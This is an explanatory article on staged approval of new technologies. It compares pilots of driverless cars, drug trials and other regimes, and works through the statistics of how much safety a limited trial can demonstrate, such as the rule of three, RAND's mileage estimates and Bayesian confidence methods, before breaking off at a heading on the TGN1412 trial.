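# What pilots of autonomous systems reveal before full approval

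## How approval in stages works

Approval in stages is a way of regulating new products whose safety nobody can establish in advance. A regulator first permits real use on a small scale, under limits, and decides about wider use after seeing the results. Regulators have approved medicines this way for decades and now do the same for driverless taxis, drones, financial products and some uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

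Regulators approve systems in stages because they need evidence from real use to establish that a system is safe, but should not let many people use it before then. Laboratory work, simulation and closed-track tests reduce the uncertainty, and small-scale use reduces it further, but some always remains. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires extensive trials before it approves a medicine, yet *Step 5*, the FDA's guide for patients, calls it "impossible" to have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval. A drug's safety becomes clearer over months and years on the market.

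A *pilot* is real operation that a regulator allows before full approval, within limits on scale, place, time or users, to inform the approval decision. *Full approval* is permission to operate or sell without the pilot's special limits, though ordinary conditions, such as requiring a doctor's prescription, may remain. *Exposure* is the amount of operation observed, such as miles driven, patients treated, flights made or conversations held.

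A count of accidents means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the city's transport planning agency, faced this problem in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). Federal data showed 681 reported collisions involving automated vehicles in San Francisco between July 2021 and May 2025. No public source gave the total miles each company had driven there, so the agency could not tell whether 681 collisions was a good or poor record.

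### The sequence of stages

Most schemes follow the same order: application, limited operation, reporting, decision, wider operation, monitoring and, if something goes wrong, a change to the approval.

A pilot tests a safety claim that officials have already examined and found credible. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which covers driverless vehicles in Great Britain, a company applies by describing its vehicles, its area of operation and its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which it designed the automation. It lists the legal requirements its vehicles cannot meet, such as the rule against leaving a motor vehicle unattended, and proposes alternative safeguards. It also submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. Officials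 audit the company's processes, examine the safety case and run spot checks on roads, on tracks and in simulation. They expect the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Whether a trial can begin without a regulator's explicit approval depends on the regulator. The British department does not guarantee applicants a permit, and a vehicle that needs an exemption must stay off the road until officials issue one. FDA reviewers, by contrast, have 30 days to object to a proposed first test of a drug in people. If they do not act, the company may begin on day 31, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

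Limited operation comes next. The SFCTA framework, a proposal for stricter permits, lists six limits a regulator can set for automated vehicles: fleet size, hours, area, top speed, type of road and weather. A small fleet leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong, and a low speed makes a collision less harmful. Limits on area, road type and weather keep the vehicle out of difficult situations, so the regulator doesn't learn how it would handle them. In drug trials, the most visible limit is the number of people, usually 20 to 80 in the first phase and up to several thousand in the third, under the federal rule in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*.

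During a pilot, British operators must notify the government of a safety-relevant occurrence within 24 hours of learning of it and submit a further report within 30 days. They also file periodic reports, at intervals that officials set for each pilot. For passenger services, the Department for Transport extends the 24-hour duty to dangerous events that hurt nobody but could reasonably have led to a collision or an injury. Such near misses are useful in a small pilot because they usually happen more often than injuries. Drug companies have comparable duties under the US regulation *21 CFR 312*, which covers safety reports during trials and annual reports.

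Poor reporting at this stage weakens every later stage. SFCTA had to demonstrate its proposed framework on synthetic data because the data companies reported under the existing rules were inadequate.

Regulators rarely approve wider use on the basis of a number alone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires at least 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles, first with a safety driver (a person who takes over when the automation fails or may fail) and then without one, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Completing those miles only entitles a company to apply. The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the state left undefined, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).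 The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) would prefer five stages with numerical thresholds, with companies that fall short returning to an earlier stage.

Regulators weigh a product's benefits as well as its risks. The National Academies note that drug reviewers are likely to tolerate more toxicity in a treatment for life-threatening cancer than in one more antihistamine. Two regulators could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from identical safety data if one were reviewing a much more beneficial product.

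The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company with a commercial permit to apply again before it enters a new area, adds a type of road or a vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For most light vehicles, the company must also complete at least 25,000 further test miles. This is sound because the earlier evidence covers only the system and conditions that someone observed. But California's list of seven changes doesn't include a software update in itself. British pilot operators must give notice before making certain software changes, which seems the better rule for a product whose behaviour depends heavily on its software.

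Monitoring continues after approval because more people are exposed than during the pilot. Studies of several hundred to several thousand patients cannot reveal every possible side effect, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*. The agency therefore collects reports of problems from manufacturers, health professionals and patients, and searches large databases of health records and insurance claims for others. It uses the findings to update the drug's label and, on rare occasions, to reconsider the approval.

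A regulator that finds a problem can narrow an approval's scope, suspend it for a time, or revoke it. California's DMV can restrict a permit by cutting the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a test driver or support worker in the vehicle, which in effect sends the company back to an earlier stage. A revocation can also be temporary, because under the same California DMV article the department must lift it once satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies.

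Regulators hold similar powers during the pilot. An FDA clinical hold delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. If the agency terminates permission to test, the company must end every trial under that permission and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug, under eCFR's *Termination* rule.

### Six regimes side by side

The sequence is much the same for a pill and a robotaxi, but the people in charge of it differ.

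| Regime | Who decides | Typical limits | Typical reports | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials (US) | FDA, with ethics boards | Number and type of patients, dose, duration | Safety reports, annual reports | FDA, an ethics board or the company |
| Road permits | California: DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for taxi services. Britain: Department for Transport, with local consent for taxi services | Fleet, area, hours, speed, weather | Collisions, system failures, miles driven | The permitting authority or the company |
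| Drone exemptions (US) | Federal Aviation Administration | Area, altitude, flights over people or out of the operator's sight | Accidents, plus data named in the exemption | Federal Aviation Administration or the operator |
| Fintech sandboxes | Financial regulator | Number of customers, size of transactions, duration | Progress and results under an agreed test plan | The regulator or the firm |
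| State AI pilots (US) | A state office or court | Permitted tasks, users, duration, human review | Data named in the agreement | The state office or court, or the company |
| Staged release of AI models | Usually the developer | Users, functions, volume of use | Largely the developer's choice, with some legal duties | The developer; a government in some cases |

In every row but the last, a public authority gives permission for the next stage. An AI developer that releases a model to successively larger groups usually makes that decision itself, so the company that gains from a wider release also judges whether the previous stage went well.

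### Three purposes of a pilot

A pilot can produce evidence of safety, help a product reach the market, or help a regulator decide what rules to write. Governments often want all three at once. Britain's scheme for driverless vehicles is meant to gather evidence of how the vehicles behave on ordinary roads and to inform later regulations, according to *Are bookable self-driving vehicles right around the corner in the UK*, an article from CILT(UK), a professional body for transport. In the statement recorded in UK Parliament's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026), the government promised independent assessment of safety and also presented the permits as a way to attract private investment and create skilled jobs.

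One pilot can serve several aims up to a point, but different aims call for different designs. A pilot meant to produce safety evidence should run in rain, near roadworks and at crowded junctions, where failures are most likely. A company preparing a commercial launch has good reason to begin on easy streets. A regulator that wants to write rules may learn most from several small pilots run in different ways, even if none is large enough to produce a reliable accident rate.

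The experts who advised SFCTA distinguished "risk management", which limits the public's exposure to possible danger, from "proof-of-safety", which demonstrates safety outcomes with statistical rigour. The agency built its framework mainly for risk management. The two aims conflict because allowing fewer cars limits how many people they can hurt but also makes the city wait longer for enough miles to judge them. A pilot in which nobody was harmed may have succeeded as risk management while proving very little about how safe the cars are.

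A trial in London shows how a pilot can suit one purpose but not another. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began offering rides in cars driven by Wayve's software, with a licensed driver behind the wheel ready to intervene. Transport for London had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Customers pay nothing extra and can switch to a conventional ride before the car arrives, so Uber can learn how many Londoners accept the offer and whether they come back.

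The service can show much less about how safe the car would be with nobody at the wheel, because the software and the driver both contribute to each mile without a crash. Records of the driver's interventions would help, but someone would have to work out what the car would have done alone in each case. The launch also taught the government little about its new permit for driverless services. The day after the launch, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies had used an ordinary private hire licence, which legally requires a human driver, and that the driverless route remained unused. The Department for Transport would not call the service a pilot, because it uses that word only for operation without a safety driver and says "trialling" when one is present. The broader definition covers both, so it is important to check whether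 a safety driver was present.

Confusion about purpose can also mislead the public. The Department for Transport's *Future of Transport Regulatory Review* (2023) records 37 responses to a British government consultation on regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which firms try out products under supervision and sometimes under relaxed rules. Some respondents warned that a small deployment in one place might not support a wider one, because local conditions could be unusual. Others feared that people would take a product's presence in a sandbox for government approval of its use everywhere. They pointed to the widespread riding of private e-scooters outside the permitted trial areas.

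### What a changed approval means

When a regulator later restricts, suspends or revokes an approval, it can mean that the pilot missed a problem, that monitoring worked, or both. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases. Monitoring would then detect the harm only after approval, even though nobody had made a mistake.

An approval can also change for reasons unrelated to the pilot. Under the state's Article 3.8, California's DMV can suspend a permit because a company let its insurance lapse, failed to answer a request for information or submitted misleading data. The product or its surroundings may also have changed since the pilot. A count of suspended permits is therefore a poor measure of how well pilots work unless it includes the reason for each suspension.

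An unchanged approval is just as ambiguous, since the regulator may have had little evidence to review. SFCTA found that as late as 2025, the DMV required no operating data from companies with commercial permits. Federal crash reports and filings to the Public Utilities Commission provided some of the missing data, but the crash reports did not include mileage, and the companies heavily redacted the first filings under the commission's new 2025 rules.

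## How much safety a limited trial can prove

An unsafe system can get through a short pilot without a failure. Rarer failures usually take longer to appear, so pilots of ordinary size can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones, and the worst failures are usually rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability of failing, p, in every trial, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. A trial is one unit of exposure, such as a mile, a patient or a decision. The system gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians take as the upper bound on p the value at which a run of n trials without failure would have only a 5% chance:

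(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If no failure occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*.

If a car completes California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/50,000, or about one failure per 17,000 miles. After 100,000 miles without a failure, the bound is about one per 33,000. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the bound is one patient in 500. An AI system that makes 100 supervised decisions without an error could still have an error rate as high as 3%.

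The bound covers only the type of failure that the testers counted. It is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes 95% confidence in such a bound from a probability that the system is safe. The confidence level means only that if the true rate were above the bound, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. To calculate a probability of safety, an assessor must also state how likely the system seemed to be safe before the test.

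A single failure raises the upper bound considerably, to about 4.7/n by the same reasoning. A car with one failure in 50,000 miles therefore has an upper bound of about one failure per 10,500 miles.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

The same formula gives the probability that a pilot includes at least one failure of a given type as 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very close to 1 − exp(−pn) for small p. The product pn is the expected number of failures. The probability is 95% when pn is 3, 63% when it is 1, and just under 10% when it is 0.1.

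If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the expected number of cases in a trial of 3,000 patients is 0.3, and the chance of seeing at least one is 26%. Doctors would still have to recognise that the drug caused the harm.

| Pilot | 95% upper bound if no failure occurs | Chance of including a failure with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | 1 per 17,000 miles | 99% |
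| 100,000 miles | 1 per 33,000 miles | Over 99.9% |
| 1,500 patients | 1 in 500 patients | 14% |
| 100 decisions | 3 in 100 decisions | 1% |

The mileages in the table look impressive only because one serious crash per 10,000 miles would be a terrible record. Whether a pilot counts as large or small depends on which type of failure matters.

### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven.

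If the cars cause no deaths during the test, the rule of three gives the distance they must drive to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Three divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. But human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so a fleet that is as safe as they are will probably have some fatal crashes too. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%, and how many to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers.

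| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

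A test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement after 11 billion miles, but only a 50% chance after 5 billion. Smaller improvements take far more driving to detect, and a 5% reduction in deaths would require 215 billion miles.

These figures rest on the assumptions that the probability of a failure is the same in every mile, that the cars do not change during the test, and that the human death rate is a known, fixed number. However, that rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. It also covers all roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, so it would be the wrong comparison for a taxi that drives only in one city at low speed. Kalra and Paddock point out that several of their choices make the required mileage too low. For instance, leaving out motorcycles would reduce the human death rate and raise the required mileage.

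They also calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 2,000 cars would cover the distance in under eight months. A large commercial service can therefore collect evidence about deaths that no pilot can, but by then the public has already been exposed to the risk.

A pilot-sized record proves little about deaths. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. By the rule of three, those miles could not rule out a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers. A 50,000-mile pilot proves even less, because a car 100 times as deadly as the average human driver would still have a 95% chance of completing it without killing anyone.

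### Measuring minor failures but not disasters

The precision of a measured failure rate depends on the number of failures recorded, regardless of the distance driven. For a reasonably large number of failures, x, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the rate, so a 20% margin requires about 96 failures. If a car brakes needlessly once every 1,000 miles, a pilot of 100,000 miles will record about 100 cases, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. Measuring the rate of deaths with the same precision would require about 96 deaths.

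A safer system is also harder to assess because it has fewer failures to count. Civil aviation met this problem decades before driverless cars. Aviation rules express the limit on catastrophic failures as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this from operation alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. One thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

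*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes different ways regulators have dealt with the gap. For design faults, including software faults, Western aviation authorities require evidence that the developers followed good practice, but not a statistical demonstration. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation requires both evidence of good production and independent checks that include statistical testing. The British approach seems sounder, because good practice reduces faults without revealing how many remain. But it works partly because each system in a nuclear plant is only one of several layers of protection, so no single system has to meet the most extreme target.

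Developers would like to use frequent minor events, such as near misses and disengagements (when a person takes over from the automation), to predict rare serious ones. These minor events are useful for finding faults, but somebody has to establish how they relate to injuries and deaths. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that fewer disengagements per mile do not imply a safer car. As the automation improves, the person behind the wheel may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. A company can also lower its disengagement rate without improving safety.

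### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three gives the same answer for a carefully engineered car and one built in a garage. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor account for the difference. The assessor begins with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. When the test has few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify the probability they assign to every possible failure rate.

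*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that a system meets a certain target. Of the many complete priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. It goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which argued that an expert can rarely be certain of a safety claim and should include the doubt in the calculation.

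Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's problem in 2020. Their assessor wants 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p. Before road testing, the assessor has some confidence, θ, that the car already meets a much stricter engineering goal, ε, one hundredth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the car just meets the goal with probability θ, and is otherwise only slightly worse than the human rate. A car of that second type is the bad car most likely to pass the test. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is acceptable is

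θ × exp(−εn) / [θ × exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) × exp(−pn)]

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

An assessor with 90% prior confidence in the car needs to see 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor with only 10% needs 476 million. The same formula gives about 273 million miles for an assessor who starts at 50%, and none for one who starts at 95%. Because the prior can supply almost all of the final confidence, it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the pilot.

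The formula also shows that a small pilot adds little confidence. If an assessor starts out 90% confident, 100,000 miles without a death raises that confidence to 90.01%. No amount of driving can support a claim of a death rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

A prior must come from evidence other than the miles in the pilot, or the assessor would count those miles twice. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, formal checks of the safety subsystems and the record of similar products. From that record, the assessor needs to know how many systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. The most convincing evidence usually concerns simple components, such as a monitor that stops the car when it approaches an obstacle too fast. Engineers can check such a monitor much more thoroughly than the machine-learning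 driving software. But Bishop and colleagues doubt that simple monitors can handle all the dangerous situations in ordinary traffic.

High prior confidence has often been wrong. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly safety assessments can fail.

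Even a modest doubt about a very strong safety argument can greatly raise the estimated risk of failure. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) considers a system whose developers claim a failure probability of one in 10 million per mission. An assessor is 90% confident in the claim but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 100. The combined probability is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the assessor's doubt.

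A small pilot is much more useful here than it was against RAND's target. If the system failed once in 100 missions on average, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 missions without a failure. After 300 successes, the combined probability in this example would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 18,000. So a short pilot can expose a system that is much worse than its developers believe, even though it can't confirm that a system is excellent.

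### Letting a fleet grow on its own record

A regulator can decide how many cars may operate next month without knowing a car's lifetime accident rate, so Bishop and colleagues ask how likely a fleet is to get through a limited amount of future operation without a mishap. In their approach, called *confidence bootstrapping*, a small fleet runs first, its safe operation supports a forecast for the next period, and the fleet grows only as far as the forecast allows.

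In the simplest version, before operation begins, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The method then assumes the worst about any faults the system may have. The worst case is a fault that causes mishaps at an intermediate rate, because one that causes them frequently would probably have caused one already, and one that almost never does is unlikely to cause one soon.

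Suppose the prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap is 90%, and the planned operation is five times as long as the mishap-free record so far. The fault that would make the future risk highest had about a 31% chance of causing a mishap during that record and has an 84% chance of causing one during the planned operation. Allowing for the probability that no such fault exists, the chance of a mishap during the planned operation is at most 6%.

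The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation for which the required confidence holds. It is a multiple of past operation, and a longer horizon requires stronger prior confidence.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
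| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

When a forecast covers 100 times as much operation as the past record, the prior confidence has to be almost as high as the confidence the regulator wants, because the record adds very little. It adds much more to forecasts over shorter periods.

Bishop and colleagues give an example of test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a month. No one can expect cars this complex to be free of faults, so the assessor is instead 80% confident that they have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. The regulator wants a 90% chance of no mishap in each period, which lets the cars operate for three times as many vehicle-months as they have already completed safely. One car runs for a month without a mishap, so three cars may run the next month. Nine cars run in the third month. The fleet then has 13 vehicle-months of safe operation, which supports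 another 39, or about 4.3 months for nine cars. This threefold rule is an approximation that holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months.

The evidence for safety is weakest in the first month, because the trial has no record yet. For that month, the method can guarantee only the 80% confidence from earlier evidence, which is less than the regulator wants for later months. A safety driver, an easy route and a low speed can reduce the risk, but the assessor must then decide how far the results apply without those protections.

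A growing fleet also reaches the limit of what its safety record supports sooner. If future operation may be up to five times past operation and the fleet size stays constant, two safe months support the next ten. If new cars join at a steady rate from the start, total operation grows with the square of time. Past and future operation together may be six times the past amount, so the total time may be √6, or about 2.45, times the past time. One safe year then supports only about another 1.45 years, rather than the five it would support with a constant fleet.

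Regulators can use this to set the pace of an expansion. In another example, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month, and the horizon falls to ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. The horizon seems a better basis for the next stage than a fixed mileage, because it ties the size of the expansion to the evidence for it. A mileage requirement alone would not limit how many cars a company with 50,000 safe miles could add, whether ten or 10,000.

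However, the method applies only to early operation, or to a system in a controlled place such as a mine, where nobody expects a mishap. A single mishap invalidates the forecast. That is reasonable early on, but any large fleet on public roads will eventually have accidents, even if it is safer than human drivers. Bishop and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover the period when some accidents have happened, but too few to measure a stable rate.

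### When failures come in clusters

These calculations are easier if trials are independent, which is rarely quite true in real operation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several reasons why failures cluster. Difficult inputs tend to arrive together, as when a car drives into bad weather. A first error can corrupt the software's internal state and make further errors more likely. In a fleet, every car may run the same software and repeat the same mistake in the same situation. One hundred cars that each drive 1,000 miles around the same dry streets provide much less information than 100,000 varied miles.

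Salako and Zhao calculated what happens when an assessor doubts that the trials are independent. In one example, the assessor starts with 75% confidence that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Confidence rises with every success if the assessor assumes independence, but if the assessor allows some chance that successive results are linked, it rises at first and then falls, even though the system never fails.

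Confidence in a system's safety can fall after a very long run of successes because the run can have other explanations. The tests may have been too easy, or the testers may have missed some failures. If the assessor cannot exclude these explanations, more successes make them relatively more plausible. A few failures can help in the long run by ruling out the possibility that every test had to give the same result, but each failure greatly increases the amount of further testing required.

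This is a worst-case result, and it does not mean that a pilot with failures is better than one without them. For example, if the assessor has good reason to think that a simple system may be free of faults, further successes do not reduce confidence. Assessors should collect separate evidence that the pilot is as demanding as ordinary use and that its monitoring catches failures. Extending the pilot on the same easy routes can't provide that evidence.

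### When the software or the surroundings change

Developers often change a system during a pilot, sometimes because the pilot revealed a fault. Zhao and colleagues note that if a car kills someone and its developers redesign it, the earlier data on deaths may become obsolete. A change meant to improve the system may also introduce new faults.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of an old safety record an assessor can reuse. In their example, an earlier version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The same figures apply when the same car moves to a new city.

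Oddly, 170 million is more than the old version originally needed. The assessor began 90% confident that the old version met the strict engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. This is a good reason to collect separate evidence about every major update instead of relying on a general expectation that new versions will be better.

Pilots also take place on particular streets and in particular seasons. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a car that operates in one city in autumn and winter, and then in spring and summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of what it meets in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, so an assessor is 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous than the colder ones. The assessor also starts with 80% confidence that the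 car fails in no more than one situation in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 during the warmer months.

With 200 failure-free tests in the warmer months, confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free tests from the colder months raises it to about 0.899, but those 1,000 tests can replace only about 120 in the warmer months. More colder-month tests would add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much this older evidence can contribute.

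The figures illustrate the method and do not come from a real fleet. The example is also favourable, because the car moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Companies usually expand in the opposite direction, from quiet streets and good weather to busy junctions and rain. An assessor would then have little reason to believe the new conditions were no worse, so the old record would be weaker evidence of safety.

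One remedy is to assess each situation separately, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for safety-critical software. This prevents thousands of easy miles from hiding a lack of difficult ones, but it leaves less evidence for each situation. If only 2,000 miles of a failure-free 100,000-mile pilot took place in heavy rain, the upper bound on the failure rate in heavy rain is one per 667 miles, compared with one per 33,000 for the whole pilot.

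### When the records are incomplete

Missed failures raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. If monitoring detects only half of all failures, then no detected failures in n trials gives an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, or 6% for 100 supervised decisions. The bound could be even higher if the supervisor tends to overlook the mistakes that the system makes most often.

Missing detail can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a car's safety monitor, which decides whether to intervene in the driving. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They compared assessors who knew the type of each failure with assessors who knew only the total number of failures.

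Knowing the type of each failure, rather than only the total, made no difference if the monitor never failed, but it could make an enormous difference after a single failure. In one example, an assessor who knew the type needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while an assessor who knew only the total needed roughly a thousandth as many. Under weaker prior assumptions, the better-informed assessor could never regain it. Failures of that type might have seemed almost impossible beforehand, so even one would be strong evidence that the monitor was unreliable. A less detailed record can therefore make a system look safer, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious. Regulators should ask for the type of each failure from the start, because it may be impossible to recover later.

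Incomplete records of human crashes can also make an autonomous system look more dangerous than it is. When Kalra and Paddock allowed for crashes that people never report, their estimate of the human crash rate rose from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. If an automated fleet reports every minor collision, comparing it with the lower figure will make it look about twice as dangerous as equally safe human drivers.

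Interventions are harder to classify than collisions. If a monitor brakes and no collision follows, analysts can't tell from that outcome whether the braking was necessary. They have to use the car's logged data to reconstruct what it would have done otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model the analysts use. The same problem arises whenever a safety driver takes over.

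## What each phase of a clinical trial can detect

Clinical trials, like road tests, can miss rare harms when the sample is too small, and a trial has far fewer patients than a road test has miles. But trials often provide better evidence of what caused a harm, because researchers can compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

### The three phases

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, each larger than the last. The table takes typical sizes and lengths from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, and success rates from Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers 10,954 development programmes. Each programme is one drug for one disease.

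| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share that moved on, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, healthy or with the disease | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | 47% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Look for signs of benefit and further side effects | 28% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Establish whether the drug works, and collect most of the safety data | 55% |

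Phase 1 participants are usually healthy volunteers, although trials of cancer drugs enroll patients with that cancer. If 80 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the upper bound on its frequency is still about 4%. A reaction that affects one person in 100 has only a 55% chance of appearing in a group of that size.

Phase 2 trials are too small to show whether a drug will benefit patients, according to the FDA, so researchers use the results mainly to design phase 3. Fairly common side effects should appear by this stage. If 200 patients take the drug, there is an 87% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 100.

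Phase 3 trials can reveal side effects that are rarer or take longer to appear, but the number of participants overstates how many people take the drug. If half the patients in a trial of 3,000 receive a placebo (an inactive treatment that looks the same), only 1,500 take the drug.

The company, an ethics board or the FDA can stop a trial in any phase. Regulators approved 92% of the applications that followed phase 3, but a programme entering phase 1 has a 6.7% chance of approval. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates did not change in the latest annual figures.

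These rates are a poor measure of safety because a drug that goes no further than phase 1 may still be safe. The share of programmes that passed phase 1 fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the fall to companies increasingly enrolling patients in phase 1, looking for early signs of benefit and dropping the drugs that seem unlikely to work.

### Raising the dose in steps

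Phase 1 trials are the clearest example of increasing exposure only after the previous step appears safe. Researchers estimate a low starting dose from animal and laboratory data and give it to a few people. If the results are acceptable, a new group receives a higher dose.

A trial of a drug for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, shows the usual pattern. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of DNDI‐6148, a novel agent for leishmaniasis* describes eight groups of eight healthy men, with six men in each group given the drug and two given a placebo. The dose doubled from 10 mg to 20, 40, 80 and 160 mg, then rose by smaller proportions to 220, 300 and 380 mg. This makes sense because doubling a higher dose is more likely to take people from a harmless dose to a dangerous one.

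Group sizes can also grow as the dose rises. The cancer trial in *BI 905711, a TRAILR2/CDH17 Bispecific Antibody, Alone or with Chemotherapy* had one patient at each of the two lowest doses and seven or eight at each higher dose.

Many cancer trials use a rule called "3 + 3". Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a side effect severe enough to rule out a higher dose, the next three receive more. If one of the first three has such a side effect, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of them has one. *A phase 1 dose escalation study of BI 831266* used a modified version and defined the maximum tolerated dose as the highest at which no more than one patient in six had such a side effect.

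Such small groups can easily miss a harmful dose. Under the standard 3 + 3 rule, a dose that severely harms 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing. Escalation protects people well against harms that affect nearly everyone at a given dose, but poorly against harms that affect only a few unusually susceptible people.

Even when the procedure works, someone may have to be hurt before the researchers find the limit. *A phase I study of high-dose rosuvastatin with standard dose erlotinib* combined a cholesterol drug with a cancer drug. One of the eight patients at the second dose level developed severe muscle breakdown and died, and the researchers set the first dose level as the maximum.

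### How the TGN1412 trial went wrong

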